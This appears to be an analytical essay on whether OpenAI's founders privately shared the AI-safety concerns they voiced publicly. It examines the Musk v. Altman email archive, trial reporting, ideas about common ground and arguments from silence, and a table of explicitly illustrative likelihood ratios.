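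The message also weakens the second premise, because it isn't in the email archive and the count of eight messages out of 79 doesn't include it. There may well be other private messages like it.

The exchange that followed fits the weak-concern version. Nadella replied some weeks later that safety and "the control problem will become real issues", but that executives should ask for federal research money instead of oversight. Altman promptly agreed and promised to change the letter so that it only left open regulating AI "if and when". By June he was planning to hold the letter back until the laboratory was running. He had raised the danger without prompting, but gave up the proposed regulator after one objection from an executive whose support he wanted.

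Field herself treats the letter as a rare example of Altman and Musk offering to give up some power. That's fair, but neither of them ran an AI laboratory yet, and they were making the offer on behalf of the industry.

### Believing one's own advertisement

People often recruit with messages they believe. A hospital that describes its patients to attract surgeons is not pretending to care about them. To use the launch drafts as evidence of pretext, critics would need to find the founders saying something different where recruits wouldn't see it.

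Musk and Altman said much the same about concentrated power. Mother Jones reports that in the hours before the launch, Musk sent Altman a remark attributed to the historian Lord Acton, that liberty "consists in the division of power". Three days earlier, Musk had written of keeping AI's power from being too concentrated "in the spirit of liberty". Altman replied to the Acton quotation with a trailer for the video game *Halo 3* that begins, "This is the way the world ends." Neither man had anything to gain from the exchange, and they seem to have enjoyed thinking of themselves as defenders of civilisation.

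The self-deception version of the argument predicts that enjoyment. Mother Jones reads the whole dispute as one about power. It finds the founders' private fear of a dictatorship striking, but observes that they are "not really interested in delegating power either". It also notes that Brockman became one of the largest donors to Donald Trump's super PAC in September 2025, and suggests that he may have feared a dictator less than he had once implied.

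In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, Hao argues that Altman chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission because he was late to the field and couldn't outspend Google, so he needed another way to attract talent and goodwill. She points to a 2013 blog post in which Altman quoted a saying that the most successful people "build religions" and added that the best way to build one is to build a company.

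Altman could have believed in the mission and also chosen it because it would work. His first email to Musk, in May 2015, is consistent with both motives, because he suggested a nonprofit and, in the same sentence, estimated how many of the top 50 researchers they could get. The blog post shows that he understood the power of a mission two years before he had this one, but not that he chose this one for its power. Many founders who believe in their companies also think about recruitment this way.

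### Decisions that may have cost something

Defenders can dispute the fourth premise by pointing to the choice of a nonprofit. In November 2015 Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, but the others went ahead with a nonprofit alone. In December 2016, according to *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that choosing a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". He said DeepMind was moving fast and that at OpenAI the "sense of urgency is not as high".

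If Musk was right, the nonprofit structure slowed the founders down in the race they most wanted to win. But they may not have expected this when they chose it, and they started planning a for-profit company the next year. OpenAI maintains that a nonprofit seemed "the right path at the time" and that the company has always been "mission-driven". Hao thinks the founders abandoned the structure because it had begun to hinder their real goal of dominating. If so, their decision to start as a nonprofit is poor evidence of commitment, since they reversed it once it held them back.

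A better example is OpenAI's decision in February 2019 not to release its language model GPT-2 in full at first, which it explained by warning that people could misuse the model. Hao told Big Think that the "doomers", the employees most afraid of AI, were behind the decision. They wanted to develop models quickly but not release them, to buy time to make them safer. Many outside experts dismissed the warning as a publicity stunt.

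If withholding the model was a stunt, it was a poor one, because it angered some of the researchers OpenAI wanted to impress. Hao says that employees who had never wanted to withhold the model resented the criticism. Her account comes from her reporting, not from the founders' letters, so the fourth premise may still be true of the letters. But it would then mean only that any sacrifices OpenAI made left little trace in the papers that lawyers published.

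OpenAI's later reversal isn't clearly hypocritical either. According to Hao, people on both sides of the company softened, partly because an open-source copy of GPT-2 appeared and did no great harm. Critics have stronger evidence from later years. Tech Brew summarises the *New Yorker* investigation as alleging that Altman "repeatedly chose to deprioritize the very safety commitments he publicly championed". If that is accurate, it suggests that his concern was weak or faded, though decisions from the 2020s can't show that he was pretending in 2015.

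The fourth premise is also hard to extend to the whole industry. Axios's *The death of AI idealism* counts Anthropic among the companies whose principles are "giving way to an arms race for market share", but also reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing terms that its rivals then accepted.

### Whether safety changed what they did

Even if critics established all four premises, they would still need to support the word "mainly" in the conclusion. It means that the founders would have made most of the same choices if they had thought AI was harmless. That is plausible for the decision to build AGI at all. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer told Altman that, looking back, he saw "an incredibly ambitious young man" putting himself in position to build a transformative technology. Asked for his personal motive, Altman began with a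 belief about building AGI that he said he had held since before OpenAI.

Ambition explains less about why the company took the form it did. An ambitious founder who thought AI was harmless would have had little reason to promise in a public charter that he would stop competing with a qualifying rival and help it. Critics can say that the promise helped recruitment and required nothing of OpenAI as long as no rival qualified. Their case would be stronger if OpenAI broke the promise when a rival did qualify, but OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced that one has.

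Musk is the hardest founder to accuse of using safety as a pretext, because he paid for much of OpenAI himself. When the AI researcher Timnit Gebru asked him why he worried more about AI than about climate change, he answered that climate change was "not going to kill everyone", according to Hao. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt had reason to portray Musk as a fraud, but Axios reports that he didn't attack Musk's concerns about the dangers of AGI. He asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety, and argued that Musk had wanted to profit from AGI at least as much as OpenAI's team did. Wanting to own AGI is compatible with fearing it, and Musk's fear gave him a reason to think he should own it.

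## The argument that shared concerns went unstated

The founders may have written little about danger because they already agreed about it. Parents whose child has a severe peanut allergy rarely text each other that peanuts can kill. They write "asked about the cake, it's fine" or "his injector is in the blue bag". A stranger who searched their phones for the word "allergy" might conclude that the parents hardly worry about it, even though many of their messages were about managing it.

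### Common ground and the rule against saying too much

Philosophers of language call this kind of shared background common ground. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) defines a claim as common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

People can take a shared belief for granted only if each knows the other holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and then sends Barney the same message. Both men know her plans, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to them jointly, either could have suggested lunch to the other without explaining why.

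*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) proposes that speakers normally follow a maxim of giving no more information than the exchange requires, which is one reason they might leave common ground unstated. In Grice's example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand him four, not six. Similarly, a founder would be giving more information than required if he explained to another founder, who already shared the concern, that AGI might kill everyone.

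Grice had doubts about his maxim against giving more information than needed, since extra information may do no harm beyond wasting time. He also considered basing his maxims on a kind of unspoken contract between people with a common task, but found that this fitted quarrels and letter writing badly, and the founders' correspondence from 2017 often involved quarrels.

In OpenAI's case, the argument is that by 2015 the founders all accepted that AGI could be catastrophic, and each knew that the others did. Their emails were practical, so they wrote about what was still unsettled, such as whom to hire, how to pay for computers and who would be in charge. On this account, they would have written little about danger even if they worried about it constantly.

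### What the founders said before OpenAI

Altman left the clearest record of prior concern. Early in 2015 he published two blog posts, which *LessWrong*, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, reprints as *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*. In the first he argued that a superhuman machine could kill everyone without being evil, perhaps by pursuing some other goal and using up resources that people need, much as we wash our hands without wishing the bacteria harm. He had learned as a student that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He also thought progress could look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". Each post is longer than all the passages in the email archive about danger from AI itself combined.

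Altman began the first post, "If you’re already afraid of machine intelligence, you can skip this one". He had meant to write only the second post, about what to do, but people who read his drafts made him realise he had to explain the danger first. The opening line fits the argument well, because he thought people who shared his fear needed no explanation. But the response to his drafts means he couldn't take that fear for granted, even among people he trusted to read them.

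He was just as open that June. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports an interview in which Altman predicted that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. He said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. The article is dated June 6, between Altman's first email to Musk about a laboratory and the plan he sent later that month. Neither email explains why AI is dangerous, but Musk could have known Altman's reasons from the blog, the press or conversation.

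Musk had backed his warnings with a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks of AI, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Two of the main organisations already working on the subject had budgets of about $1 million a year each. At the trial, Musk remembered raising AI safety with "anyone and everyone", and Axios quotes him recalling his brother's complaint that it was "a buzzkill".

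Both men also knew *Superintelligence*, the book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that did most to spread the fear. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes its thesis that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

Readers of the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* argued in the comments about how much this background mattered. One commenter, who had read leaked emails from people in similar positions, believed that powerful people never meet to discuss such considerations rationally. Another thought this was overstated, writing that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom at least once in 2015, and that the founders clearly had "lengthy, reflective discussions" from the beginning. This commenter gave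 no source for those discussions. A third had found that the book made it harder to think clearly about AI, because it makes "lots of distinctions and few claims". If so, two people could both admire the book and still form different plans.

The first commenter found no sign of such discussions in meeting minutes and took that as evidence that they didn't happen. But the same commenter wrote that "power talk happens on the phone" to avoid a paper trail. If that is true, the lack of such discussions in the minutes proves very little.

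The public evidence is much better for Altman and Musk than for Brockman and Sutskever. Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of his second post, and neither Brockman nor Sutskever was among them. We have to rely mostly on the letters to find out what those two took for granted.

### What the letters take for granted

People reveal their assumptions by what they don't explain. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. She doesn't announce that she has a sister, but her excuse only makes sense if she has one.

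In several messages, the founders likewise assumed a danger without stating it. Altman's first question to Musk, whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, would be odd if AI were harmless. When Sutskever answered the criticism of OpenAI's openness in 2016, he used the term "hard takeoff" without defining it for Musk, Altman or Brockman. Two years later, Brockman wrote about "the safety/control problem" as if Musk knew which problem he meant. Nobody asked in reply what the danger was.

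This is good evidence that the writers expected their readers to accept the danger, but weaker evidence that the readers already did. Bob may never have heard of Alice's sister, but he will probably believe she exists as soon as Alice mentions meeting her at the airport. Philosophers call this accommodation. Musk's quick "Yup" to Sutskever could mean that he knew the argument well, or that he was happy to go along with it.

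Stalnaker also notes that common ground can be a pretence, even one that everybody recognises, because people can accept a claim for the purpose of a conversation without believing it. Critics could therefore agree that the founders treated AI as dangerous among themselves, but still maintain that they were all pretending. The absence of explanations is consistent with either pretence or sincere belief. Musk's $10 million is better evidence that he, at least, believed AI was dangerous.

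### Conversations outside the file

Another explanation is that the founders did discuss safety, but the published papers don't include those discussions. They talked a great deal outside their emails. Musk answered Altman's first message with "Probably worth a conversation", and Brockman sent the draft launch post after a phone call. In July 2017 Sutskever had an idea for getting exclusive access to Cerebras's chips that was "best to discuss on a call". In December 2018 Altman told Musk he was happy to talk about fundraising and hardware, but "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

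These examples count against the defenders' argument, because the founders were leaving money and hardware for conversation. If they did this habitually, the archive also understates how much they discussed those subjects, and safety might make up an even smaller share of a complete record.

A few messages summarise what people said in person. On July 13, 2017, Brockman texted Zilis an account of a meeting with Musk. They had discussed when to show off OpenAI's video-game bot, how many processors to buy, a possible merger with Cerebras, whether a nonprofit was still the right structure, and a donor Musk meant to approach. The account is complete apart from one partly redacted line, and it doesn't mention safety. Zilis's report of a talk with Altman that September covers the company's structure, trust, fundraising and communications. But her notes from August include the demand that no one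 person control AGI, and Brockman's journal notes on a September call include a line about existential risk.

In this small sample, the conversations seem to have covered much the same mix of subjects as the emails. But the people who wrote the summaries also chose what to include, and may have left out what their readers already knew.

Two missing exchanges about safety left traces in the correspondence. One was about the 2015 regulation letter, and the other was about the safety "fig leaf" at other laboratories.

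OpenAI itself published all the messages with long redactions, and it had little reason to hide evidence that it took safety seriously, though the redactions could still cover some safety reasoning. Several of them directly follow technical or commercial material, such as Musk's idea in February 2016 for linking neural networks together. The one most likely to cover safety reasoning is from July 2017, when Musk warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied that OpenAI should eventually become a "Government project", and the next lines are redacted.

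The lawyers' selection is harder to assess. Musk's lawyers, who accused Altman of faking his fear of AI, had a reason to publish any email from 2015 in which he sounded afraid. Neither side had as clear a reason to publish a discussion of misalignment from 2017. It would have helped OpenAI's reputation, but it might also have given Musk's lawyers something to quote about known dangers.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers limited discussion of AI safety at the trial. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that "We all could die because of AI", she answered that it was ironic for Musk to have a company in the same field. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, she added, "we aren't going to get into those issues". She told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Safety still came up in testimony. The Business Standard's *AI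 safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reports that Musk testified about AI surpassing people, and Stuart Russell about the risks of companies competing to dominate the technology.

The judge's warning can explain why witnesses said little in 2026 about what the founders had feared, but not the email archive, because most of those emails were already public by the end of 2024.

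### When silence is evidence

Silence is evidence only if it is surprising. Wallach (2019) states the test in *Inference from absence*: "If it were true, I would have had good evidence for it by now." An archaeologist who carefully digs up a village and finds no pottery from some period can reasonably conclude that nobody lived there then. Failing to find the fossil of a rare animal is much less informative, because few animals leave fossils.

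According to Wallach, if a search has a one-in-ten chance of detecting a trace that exists, finding nothing favours absence by a factor of only about 1.1. If the chance is eight in ten, the factor is about 5. Both figures allow for a small chance that a stray trace came from somewhere else. Written history usually resembles the first case, because authors have many reasons for not mentioning something.

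Those factors are likelihood ratios, and Bayes' rule gives the way to use them. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, state the rule in terms of odds:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio here is the chance that the founders would not mention danger in their private correspondence if safety was mainly a public justification, divided by the chance that they would not mention it if they shared a real concern. This example starts with a reader who is undecided, with odds of one to one. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

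| Where the silence occurs | Chance of silence if safety was a justification | Chance of silence if the concern was real | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief in the first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email about salaries | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A decision where safety has a price | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| The same decision, with half the messages missing | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |

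An email about salaries would probably not mention danger whether or not the founders were worried about it, so the omission moves the reader's belief only from 50 to 51 percent.

The ratios for separate emails can be multiplied only if the silences are independent of one another. If they were, twenty such emails, each with a ratio of 1.06, would give a combined ratio of about 3 and bring the reader's estimate to 75 percent. But if the founders didn't mention danger because they had agreed about it years earlier, that one fact explains all twenty silences, and the twentieth adds almost no evidence to the first. Most of the 71 messages that don't state a danger from AI itself are of this kind.

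**Silence when safety requires a sacrifice.** Suppose the founders are deciding whether to release a risky system before a rival does. A founder with a real concern would very likely raise it, because the danger bears directly on the decision and the others may disagree about how much to sacrifice. If the chance of silence is 80 percent for a founder without the concern and 20 percent for one with it, a single message that omits safety moves a reader from even odds to 80 percent confidence that the writer wasn't concerned.

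The last row allows for missing records. If the public sees only half of what the founders wrote about such decisions, the chance of seeing a mention of danger falls from 80 to 40 percent for a founder with a real concern, and from 20 to 10 percent for a founder without one. Silence is then only 1.5 times as likely from a founder without the concern as from one with it, down from 4 times, so defenders are right that an incomplete file matters a great deal.

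Missing records don't weaken the evidence from messages that mention danger. With the same numbers, such a message is four times as likely to appear if the founder has a real concern (80 percent against 20), and the ratio is the same if half the records are missing (40 percent against 10). Brockman's warning about a careless race and Altman's message about the safety team's worries, both from January 2018, are therefore evidence of real concern. The ratio for these messages may be less than four to one, because Musk read them and a founder might have wanted to impress him.

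The numbers account for only these two explanations. A founder with a weak concern about safety would fall between them, and might write exactly the letters we have.

The meaning of a silence also depends on whether anybody asked a question. In the first of two studies, Young and colleagues had 325 people read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether tax reforms had worked. When the politician would have liked to say yes, readers took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed. They drew this conclusion more strongly if the politician was the finance minister, or if the question came up in Parliament, where lying was illegal. Someone who ignores a question has chosen not to answer it, but in most of the founders' emails, nobody had asked them about danger.

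Three outsiders raised safety with the founders in 2016: Hassabis, *The New York Times*, and a fact-checker at *Wired*. Each time a founder gave reasons in writing, though two of the three answers were for publication. Musk's silence in September 2017 is more telling. Sutskever and Brockman told him directly that he might become a dictator, and his published replies don't address this. However, they had asked to meet that day, so he may have answered in person.

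There is no formula for deciding which row of the table fits a particular letter. *Revisiting the Argument from Silence* cites the scholar Lange's conclusion that each argument from silence needs its own assessment and can only be suggestive. Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed to build "safe AGI" probably falls between the first two rows, because safety was part of the goal he was planning for, but he wasn't choosing between safety and money.

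### Agreement about the danger left most questions open

Altman's second post from 2015 shows how much remained to be settled. He wrote that working out what to do was "just very hard" and that "the more one thinks about it the less possible it seems". He suggested that regulators regularly see what leading companies' systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, let outsiders review parts of the code, and get a person's approval for each step of a program's self-improvement. He wasn't optimistic that these rules would stop anything except accidents.

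A founder could agree with every sentence of this and still have to decide which precautions OpenAI should adopt, when they should begin and how many people should work on them. If people leave out what they already agree on, the letters should still discuss these unsettled questions. Grice's maxims also require people to say enough, and someone who lists what it takes to build safe AGI but leaves out anything that would make it safe has said too little.

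If the founders shared a concern that AI is dangerous, they should rarely have stated it outright but often have written about precautions. Parents of a child with a peanut allergy, for example, don't text each other that peanuts are deadly, but they do write about cakes and injectors. The founders' letters rarely state the danger outright, as this predicts, but they rarely discuss precautions either.

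People who agree about a danger can also draw opposite conclusions. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blog post that Hassabis sent to Musk, appeared six days after OpenAI's launch. It imagines an atomic bomb that anyone could build, but that destroys a hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. To prevent any one country from monopolising the bomb, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed. The post argues that the danger OpenAI's founders feared from AI is a reason not to make it open.

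The founders may not have feared the same thing. Stalnaker calls a conversation defective when the speakers' assumptions differ, as when Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Such a mismatch can go unnoticed for a long time. Altman's blog posts mostly described a machine that was indifferent to people, while Musk's letters most often warned that DeepMind would win. The two could agree that AI was dangerous while meaning different things. The 2017 quarrel seems to have exposed another mismatch, over whether any one of the founders could safely be in control.

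Agreement from 2015 could also become outdated. Altman had written that superhuman AI was "probably still decades away", but in July 2017 Sutskever thought there might be a real chance of AGI in as little as four years. That would leave much less time to prepare, and the earlier agreement doesn't explain why nobody mentioned this new problem. That September, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success", which suggests that they had accepted the danger in principle without thinking it through.

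### The defenders' replies

Defenders can answer that Musk was the wrong person to write to about precautions. He paid for the laboratory and helped recruit for it, but he didn't run its research. The archive doesn't include the safety team's discussions or Amodei's notes, which is a good reason not to treat the letters as a record of everything OpenAI did about safety.

The argument is less convincing as an account of what the founders chose to tell Musk. By his own testimony, he bored his family by talking about AI safety. He should have been the person most interested in how the safety work was going, yet he never asks about it in the published letters. When Sutskever sent him a progress report in June 2017, Musk replied that it was great and that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

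Another reply is that in 2017 nobody knew how to align an AGI, so the founders had no technical choices to discuss. In 2015 Altman had written that nobody knew how to build in the rules he proposed, but he wanted people to start the necessary research immediately, and he described it as "almost entirely separate" from ordinary work on AI. A laboratory that agreed would have had to budget for that research and hire people to do it. The letters contain many budgets and hiring plans, but they are for other work.

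The best reply is that the founders thought building AGI first was itself the main precaution. In his second post, Altman wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" because he thought what happened with the first superhuman system was likely to be very important. He published this before he suggested a laboratory to Musk. Sutskever's hope in 2017 of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born" depends on the same premise. If the founders all accepted that premise, they could have written emails about processors out of concern for safety without needing to say so.

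This reply would excuse anything if it had no limit, since every purchase and every salary would count as a safety precaution. A founder who wanted to win only for the sake of safety should also be able to say when OpenAI should stop trying. The founders did write down such a condition in the Charter, which promises to help a careful rival. Musk answered the draft with "Sounds fine", which could mean that he had agreed with it for years or that he had stopped paying attention.
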